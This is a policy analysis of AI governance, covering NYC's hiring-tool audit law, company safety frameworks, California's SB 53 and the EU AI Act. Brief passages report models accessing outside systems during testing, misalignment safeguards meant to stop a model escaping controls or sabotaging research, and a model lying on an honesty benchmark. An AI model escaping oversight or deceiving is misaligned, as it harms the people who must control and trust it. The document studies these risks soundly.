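Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), employers who use software to choose among job applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results. The city prescribes the test in detail, including the calculations. Texas, by contrast, did not make its defence depend on a recent test for unequal results. But New York City's law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and in practice each employer judges whether its own tool does.

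The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, after two rounds of draft rules and two delays.

### Calculating an impact ratio

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its members who move forward in the hiring process. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the example of a tool that screens CVs. White applicants have the highest rate, with 412 of 797 moving forward, compared with 170 of 390 Black applicants:

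selection rate for Black applicants = 170 / 390 = 43.6%

selection rate for white applicants = 412 / 797 = 51.7%

impact ratio for Black applicants = 43.6 / 51.7 = 0.84

The auditor does the same for men and women, and for combinations such as Asian women. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination.

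The ratio is unreliable for small groups. In the same example, 7 of 17 Native American women move forward, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. If one more had moved forward, the ratio would have been 0.90. The department therefore lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the employer publishes the group's size and selection rate.

Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio, which isn't true of most judgements under NIST's framework. But they may not have the same data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the auditor still has to decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The department's example also pools applicants to several employers, which *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises for blurring the differences between jobs. Some invented figures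 show how much this can matter:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Job B | 60 of 300 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 400 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 1.00 |

The tool selects Black applicants less often for each job, but the pooled ratio shows perfect equality because a larger share of Black applicants applied for the job that was easier to get.

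The law also sets no minimum score. In another of the department's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might break other discrimination laws. A similar law for chatbots would make the company ask the 500 questions about self-harm and publish the score, however bad.

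Applicants are supposed to put pressure on employers by avoiding biased tools. Employers must notify applicants at least ten business days before using a tool and include instructions for requesting a different selection process. But employers don't have to offer one.

### Who decides whether the law applies

The 2021 law does not define "substantially assist or replace". Under the department's rule, an employer's use of a tool meets this test only if the employer does at least one of three things:

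- relies solely on the tool's output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's

Ray and Paretti (2022), writing for the employment law firm Littler, welcomed the first draft of the rules for its clarity and noted that it limited the law's scope.

Suppose an employer combines a software score with an interview and a work sample. If the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, the employer needs an audit. If all three count equally, it doesn't need one, even though the software is the same. Consumer Reports' *New Research* adds that if a hiring manager actually pays most attention to the score, it isn't clear how anyone would find out.

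The department's definition is more precise than the law's wording but hardly easier for an outsider to check, because the answer depends on a company's internal procedures or on what a recruiter was thinking. A recruiter who sorts 2,000 applications by score and reads the top 50 may sincerely believe the score is a minor factor, even though it alone eliminated the other 1,950 people. The rule probably covers this case, since it applies to early screening as well as final decisions, but the employer first decides whether it does. Colorado's wider law on automated decisions has a similar trigger, "materially influences".

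*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) examined the 46 public comments on the second draft of the rules. Civil society groups often wanted to remove the "substantially assist" criterion because they expected employers to use it to declare themselves exempt, while industry wanted to keep it. An interviewee in *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) blamed a "quite heavy lobby" by larger employment companies for narrowing the law. *Auditing Work* also points out that the technical definition leaves out models whose weights people set by hand, even if those weights are deliberately discriminatory.

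### The search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices in autumn 2023, as a job applicant might. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the top providers of internships. Students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any errors.

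They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, including 14 reports and 12 notices among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City. The list also included employers identified in a pilot study of published audits, so the share among employers in general was probably lower.

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document, and some of them are lawful:

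| What the employer may have done | Is this a violation? |
|---|---|
| Used no automated tool | No |
| Used a tool without knowing about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| Decided that the law does not cover its tool | Depends on how it uses the tool |
| Used a tool while still looking for an auditor | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| Paid for an audit and kept it private | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
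| Sent the notice by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit summary |
| Published the documents where few people would find them | Possibly, because the summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They can count the employers that complied but can't calculate a compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many employers the law covers.

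Published audits are weak evidence that hiring tools in general are fair. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. The tools in those audits may have been fair, but auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Some of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report with low ratios in two categories before the students began their search.

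The number of public reports has since grown. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 by early November 2024, still very few for a city with many thousands of employers.

### What companies changed

Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City because of the law. This is the clearest known case of the law changing an employer's conduct. The change may not have made hiring fairer, because human recruiters can discriminate too and the law doesn't require anyone to publish impact ratios for human recruiters' decisions.

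Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts, so their evidence about employers is mostly second-hand. One auditor compared clients' reactions to "the stages of grief", starting with claims that they must have sent the wrong data. Some clients had never collected data on ethnicity or gender and wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased. Another had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women. The formula the law prescribes is of little use with such data. The law does not bind the tools' vendors, who often resisted giving auditors access to data.

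Some interviewees were more positive. They said the law had led clients to adopt broader practices, such as better data governance, staff training and a single document describing each AI system, which staff could use to join discussions about it. Many of these interviewees also sell such services, which gives them a reason to be optimistic. Better records may lead to better tools, but the researchers do not report how many tools were fixed.

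### The Comptroller's audit and enforcement in 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The potential problems concerned the quality and data of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, and publication, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

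All 32 companies had published something, so the department did not have to guess which employers used a covered tool. It still apparently missed breaches of the law's more specific requirements. It had a workbook for such reviews but did not use it, and it did not consult the city's technology office, although it could have.

The department relied mainly on complaints. When state auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the auditors made 12 test calls and that there were two real complaints in two years. Complaints might be rare even if the hotline worked perfectly, because rejected applicants rarely know whether software scored them or how much the score counted.

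The department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to clarify how to file complaints, train staff, track each case, monitor whether companies renew their audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why it received so few complaints, set up a process to look for violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. It cited limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, although it had hardly looked for any.

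Wright and colleagues think the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that auditors think it allows proactive enforcement. The law's text partly supports both views. It lets the city's lawyers go to court without waiting for a complaint, but it doesn't specifically let the department demand a company's hiring procedures.

Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, took over the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in January 2026. His department's first priorities were hidden fees and subscription traps, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). By November it had more money and staff and was enforcing the law more aggressively in general, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports. It has also won large penalties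 on behalf of job seekers, including about $2.3 million that it announced one employment agency must pay in a case over illegal advance fees. However, there is no sign of a 2026 penalty under Local Law 144. In the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the city council ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees.

### Why so few employers published audits

Unclear scope is the reason employers themselves give most often. Only 26 of the 391 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. Some may not have used any such tool, but an employer hiding a bad result could give the same answer.

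Legal advice explains better than the law's scope why employers would pay for an audit of a covered tool and then keep it private. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case, and a ratio above 0.8 does not guarantee protection. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore think it safer to break the city's law. This is an inference from the employers' incentives and the auditors' accounts, since no employer has admitted receiving such advice.

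The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts separately, so using an unaudited tool for a year could cost an employer between about $182,000 and $547,000. By comparison, a tutoring company paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that allegedly rejected older applicants. A Local Law 144 audit would not have caught that bias, because it does not cover age. Groves warns that companies may treat weak penalties as a cost of doing business, or wait to see whether the regulator enforces them. The low chance of being caught probably matters more than the amount. If an employer puts that chance at 1 in 200, the expected cost of the maximum penalty for a full year is only about $2,700.

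Weak enforcement therefore lets employers stretch the definition or hide an audit with little risk. More inspectors would help, but they would still have to prove how much weight a recruiter gave a score. Wright and colleagues would instead apply the law to any tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. An inspector could then tell whether the law applies by looking at the software, though some employers would have to audit tools that barely affect their decisions.

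A wider definition would not remove the legal risk of publishing a bad result. The city cannot waive federal discrimination law, but Congress could protect employers from lawsuits based on their published audits. More employers might then publish, but the protection would also remove one of the few consequences of a bad ratio.

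## AI companies' own safety frameworks and California's SB 53

New York City wrote the test for whether its audit law covers an employer's software, though it lets employers apply the test themselves. The companies that train the most capable AI models, by contrast, write the safety rules they promise to follow. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine the largest of these companies for breaking their own rules, which gives them a reason to take more care but also to promise less.

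### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to red-team their models, guard their weights against theft, and report publicly on what the models could do, but they did not promise to hold a model back if the tests went badly.

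Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether 16 companies had kept these commitments. The commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no questions. They then searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024, and gave the company a point for each question they found enough evidence to answer yes.

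The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their weights, so 17% may well understate what they do. The scores also can't show that the commitments changed anything, because a company may have been testing its models before it promised to. Some of the 30 questions, such as whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, are nearly as vague as the original commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

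### What a safety framework contains

Companies' safety frameworks added the missing stopping point. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, other developers promised to write their own. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

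OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how such a document works. In the version of April 2025, OpenAI tracks three areas of ability that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each area it describes a High and a Critical level. The rules for cybersecurity look like this:

| Part | What OpenAI wrote | What it left open |
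|---|---|---|
| Capability levels | High: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. Critical: it can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | How well defended a "reasonably hardened" target is |
| Tests | Automated tests before release, with warning scores set in advance, and deeper studies if the company's safety group wants them | The final call is a "holistic judgment" |
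| Safeguards | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt further development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | How much protection is sufficient |
| Who decides | A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision | Whether the chief executive waits for the group's advice |

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

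OpenAI's safety framework is much more specific than NIST's risk management framework because it ties named abilities to named consequences. But OpenAI itself chooses the tests, grades the results, and decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

### One commitment, phrase by phrase

OpenAI has a second document for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy California's law and the European code of practice for general-purpose models. Its main promise about releasing a dangerous model sounds firm, but most of its phrases leave the decision to the company:

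| Phrase | Does it bind OpenAI? |
|---|---|
| "If residual risks associated with the model" | No. OpenAI estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards |
| "exceed acceptable risk levels" | No. OpenAI decides what is acceptable and gives no number here |
| "the model is not deployed" | Yes. Outsiders can see whether OpenAI has released a model, though not whether its own staff are using it |
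| "unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" | Partly. OpenAI must add something, but may choose what |
| "that sufficiently minimize risk" | No. OpenAI decides what is sufficient |

An inspector could easily confirm that OpenAI had released a model, but to show a breach, the inspector would also have to prove that the risk was unacceptable by a measure OpenAI sets for itself. OpenAI promises to document why it considers the risks acceptable and when that reasoning might no longer hold. A regulator could compare this document with internal emails, and an email in which a senior manager called the risk unacceptable would be strong evidence.

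### Two studies of the wording

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, analysed the framework's April 2025 text clause by clause. They considered what each clause meant for the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. They then classified each clause by strength, according to whether it allowed, encouraged, requested or demanded an action. They also compared the risks OpenAI chose to evaluate with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk compiled at MIT.

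As Coggins and colleagues read the framework, OpenAI requested evaluations in only three of the 24 categories and required them in none. The chief executive could reject the safety group's advice or act without it. They therefore concluded that the framework did not guarantee any mitigation.

This test is severe, because they found no demands partly on the grounds that a document cannot stop a chief executive who ignores it, and hardly any company policy would pass on that basis. The figure of three in 24 also leaves out the testing OpenAI does outside the framework, such as tests for bias. Their finding about the chief executive is harder to answer, because one person could still overrule the result even if OpenAI defined every threshold precisely.

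In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

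| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Immature science may explain why even the best practices score only 39% for analysing risks, but it is a poor explanation for low governance scores. A company needs no new science to put an executive in charge of risk or have internal auditors examine safety decisions. Yet the median score for a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

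Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

The grades measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than that. They also record whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also worked on this study, and a company could reasonably dispute it. But the 54% figure is useful for answering claims that stronger commitments are impractical, since at least one competitor had already made each of them on paper.

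### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic, which had the best score, soon withdrew its best-known promise. Its original policy required it to pause if a model reached a certain capability before a certain safeguard was in place. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not include that commitment. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, risk reports with provisions for outside review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4.

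Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to keep what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent. Two of its staff were blunter, as reported in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article on the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Chief scientist Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, wrote that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities".

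Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under that pressure. But the pressure is a real drawback of specific commitments, and it is dangerous mainly because the company runs the tests itself. An independent examiner could have reduced the danger without Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause. Anthropic would still have been at a disadvantage if it paused alone, which was Kaplan's objection.

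Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Gallagher notes that two other critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a first-person defence of the rewrite, replies that people should judge each change on its merits rather than presume it is bad. The writer says they would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if they had thought of future changes as presumptively bad. The warning is fair, because companies that expect criticism for every revision will promise less at the start.

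GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* narrowly sides with Anthropic. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company would not follow in practice, and that the new risk reports are valuable, though they still rely largely on self-reporting. But it warns that other developers may use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

GovAI is probably right that openly withdrawing a promise is better than secretly breaking it. Anthropic's original promise was specific enough for anyone to notice its removal, but the company removed it anyway. Nobody outside Anthropic could hold the company to it, and its competitors had no equivalent duty.

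### What SB 53 requires

California has partly filled the first of those gaps with SB 53, which the legislature passed in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts to work out another approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

SB 53's main duties fall on developers that train models with more than a specified amount of compute and have revenues above $500 million (California Legislature, 2025). These duties concern catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so they don't cover a chatbot that gives one user a method of self-harm.

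SB 53 requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). The framework must cover topics including capability thresholds and how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice.

SB 53's clause on standards requires developers to describe their approach, but not to adopt any particular standard. OpenAI says in its legal framework that NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001 inform its approach. That may well satisfy the clause, but readers cannot tell from it which of NIST's 72 subcategories OpenAI follows.

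Anthropic listed several other duties when it endorsed the bill. Developers must publish a report on catastrophic risk before deploying a powerful new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, give it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic added that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did, in which case the law's main effect is to make it harder for them to stop.

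Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

### An incentive to write vaguely

SB 53 penalises developers for not doing what they promised, and a developer can avoid that penalty by taking more care or by promising less. For example, two developers might each do one week of outside testing before giving a thousand employees access to a model that is good at hacking. If one had promised four weeks of testing in its framework and the other had promised "appropriate testing", they would have taken the same risk, but only the first would clearly have broken the law.

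A $1 million fine is unlikely to frighten these companies. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, and at that rate the company takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. But a public finding that a company broke a safety law could drive away customers and staff, so its lawyers have good reason to remove promises that the law does not require.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate framework for legal purposes. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher objects that the enforceable promises in the legal document are vague, because it defines risk tiers without attaching binding mitigations to them, and that the detailed promises are voluntary.

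OpenAI's two documents differ in a similar way. The middle tier for cyberattacks in its legal framework shares much of its wording with the Preparedness Framework's High level, and the top tier closely matches Critical. The Preparedness Framework calls for halting further development when a model reaches Critical, but the legal framework doesn't assign particular safeguards to its tiers.

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping two documents. They might stop making ambitious promises if every one became enforceable, whereas a voluntary policy lets them try safeguards that may not work. OpenAI writes that it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law, but the framework's promises may then be no more enforceable than before SB 53. Vague wording also has causes other than the law, because the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025 already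 contained a lot of it.

Some parts of SB 53 do limit developers' discretion. A developer must address every required topic in its framework and cannot mislead the public about its compliance. The law would still have allowed a rewrite like Anthropic's, but it requires developers to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

The duties that do not depend on the framework's wording are probably more useful. A developer must report critical incidents even if its promises were vague. Whistleblower protection covers specific and substantial dangers to the public from catastrophic risk as well as breaches of the law, so an employee can report a dangerous model even if the company has fully followed its framework.

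Negligence law may also favor detailed frameworks. In a finding reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The finding creates no duty by itself, but a plaintiff could cite it. A developer that had followed a detailed framework would then have better evidence of care than one that had promised to do whatever was appropriate.

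People who want the law to do more disagree about who should write the details. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a national version would need an agency with the power to change which developers the law covers and what their frameworks must contain, because Congress can take years to amend a law. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, thinks the lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that policymakers should not write technical standards, but she does not want the companies to write them either. She points to American accounting, where an independent board of experts writes the rules under a federal regulator. Under such a system, a developer could not lower its legal risk by writing vague duties for itself.

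### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

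The disputed clause is in a table in the Preparedness Framework. For models that are High in cybersecurity, the table requires safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to stop a model from causing harm on its own initiative, for example by sabotaging research or escaping the company's controls.

The Midas Project reads this to mean that the model needed the safeguards because OpenAI treated it as High, and that this alone was enough. OpenAI reads it as requiring the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

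Some of the text supports OpenAI's position. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the neighbouring column, where OpenAI explains that an autonomous model able to bypass its controls could undermine its efforts against every other risk. The misalignment safeguards are evidently meant to address that danger. OpenAI also says elsewhere in the framework that it chooses safeguards by first identifying how the harm could plausibly happen.

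The Midas Project's reading fits the words better, however, because the instruction contains no condition about autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI may make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. That implies OpenAI should make this claim in a safeguards report, where its safety group would assess the evidence, rather than use it as a reason to skip the report. OpenAI admits in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for such a report, because the monitoring does not prevent harm as it happens.

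OpenAI's reading also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which OpenAI could not establish. It had no robust test for this and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's system card reports that US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's confidence, but it does not prove that the model could run an attack alone, because the testers were experts using it as a tool.

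OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to make the intended meaning explicit in later versions. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. It would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that it lacked fair notice of what the rule required, since it wrote the rule. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

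OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. If a precautionary label creates legal duties, strict enforcement could make companies slower to apply one next time, which is the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and Gallagher mentions no enforcement in a later account of the dispute. OpenAI now names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, and its section on mitigations has no equivalent of the disputed clause. The document is undated, so it does not show which text bound OpenAI in February. If the same dispute arose today, OpenAI could argue that violating the Preparedness Framework does not violate the framework that California enforces.

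### Arguments about scope at xAI and Google

Gallagher describes two other disputes in which a company argued that its promise did not cover a particular model. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time.

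Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model. It later said it had also done further safety evaluations.

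A score of 71.9% was clearly over the 50% limit, and without a numerical limit outsiders would have had much less to criticise. But xAI had left itself room to argue about which models the limit covered, as many New York employers did about which hiring tools needed an audit. An exact threshold therefore needs an equally exact statement of when it applies. A score of 49% against a limit of 50% also raises the possibility that developers aim for the number itself, and a model just under the limit may be barely more honest than one just over it.

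### A pause at OpenAI

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it was still preparing the next version as its models reached that level in cybersecurity, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training, while it strengthened its safeguards. It also isolated its research systems more strictly and further restricted their network access.

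The pause changed how OpenAI developed its models, and it resembles the framework's instruction to halt further development at the Critical level, although it applied to only one training run. An unreleased model had also just accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test, which would have given OpenAI a reason to stop even without a framework.

### The unpublished federal testing framework

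The Trump administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in the same month. The president's order behind it asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

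CBS News reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September 2026, and there is no sign that the White House has released it since. Officials could have good reason to keep some test questions secret, since developers might train their models on them, but that would not justify hiding which models a company should submit, how long the government has to test them, or what happens after a bad result. Until the White House publishes at least these details, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework is specific or whether a company has followed it.

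## The European Union: general duties in law, details in technical standards

The European Union (EU) tried to get the benefits of both general principles and specific instructions. In the AI Act of 2024, its legislators set general duties for companies that provide high-risk AI systems and relied on private standards bodies to write the technical detail. Most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards weren't ready, so legislators postponed the duties until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which started on time, with a code of practice in place of standards.

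### How a standard gains legal effect

High-risk systems are either stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, education or credit assessment, or parts of products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices. Dhiman lists the main duties, including risk management (Article 9 of the Act), data governance (Article 10), human oversight (Article 14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

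The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard on each subject. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. The Commission reviews the result and can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that a system that conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. A provider may ignore the standard, but must then show compliance another way.

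Colorado and Texas attached legal advantages to frameworks that other bodies had written for other purposes. The Commission, by contrast, can reject a document that doesn't fit the Act. In May 2024 its AI Office indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. That standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work in general, while the Act is about whether a particular system is fit to sell. Rejecting it was reasonable, but it meant JTC 21 had to write a new standard.

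### Risk management, from Article 9 to the draft

An ordinary consumer chatbot is usually not high-risk under the Act, but software that ranks job applicants is. Under Article 9, a company selling such software must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and test the product. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not set an acceptable level.

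The matching draft standard is prEN 18228, a 71-page document that iTeh Standards lists as *AI Risk Management*. It breaks the duty into stages:

1. Managers adopt a policy for deciding how much risk is acceptable, and the company sets criteria.
2. The company describes the product's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and lists the hazards.
3. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and evaluates the result.
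4. It plans its tests, runs them and reports on them.
5. It chooses controls in a set order of preference and verifies them.
6. It judges the remaining risk, hazard by hazard and overall, and keeps collecting information after the product goes on sale.

Annexes give examples of hazards and harms, and discuss fundamental rights and the evidence a company needs for its criteria.

This is much more demanding than NIST's framework. But like Article 9, the draft leaves open how much risk is acceptable. It requires providers to set objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

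New York City prescribes how to calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio but sets no minimum. Under the European draft, the company might choose the ratio as its measure and 0.7 as its minimum. An auditor could check that the company set the figure before testing and that the product met it. The auditor could also question the company's evidence for 0.7, but the standard contains no number that would show 0.7 was too low. The company has a reason to choose a lenient figure, much as California's SB 53 gives AI developers a reason to promise less.

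JTC 21 had the same difficulty as NIST, because one document has to cover software that ranks job applicants and software that helps run a power grid. The draft leaves room for other standards or regulations to require specific methods for particular systems, and those would be a better place for numbers. Until somebody writes them, a firm that turns from Article 9 to the technical standard for details will learn what steps to take and what records to keep, but not how safe its product has to be.

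For most stand-alone systems, the provider also does its own conformity assessment, so nobody outside the company has to examine its criteria before the product goes on sale.

### Forty-one months to the first standard

The Commission originally gave CEN and CENELEC less than two years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, due by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | After a missed deadline, it extends the date to August 2025, which the standards bodies also miss |
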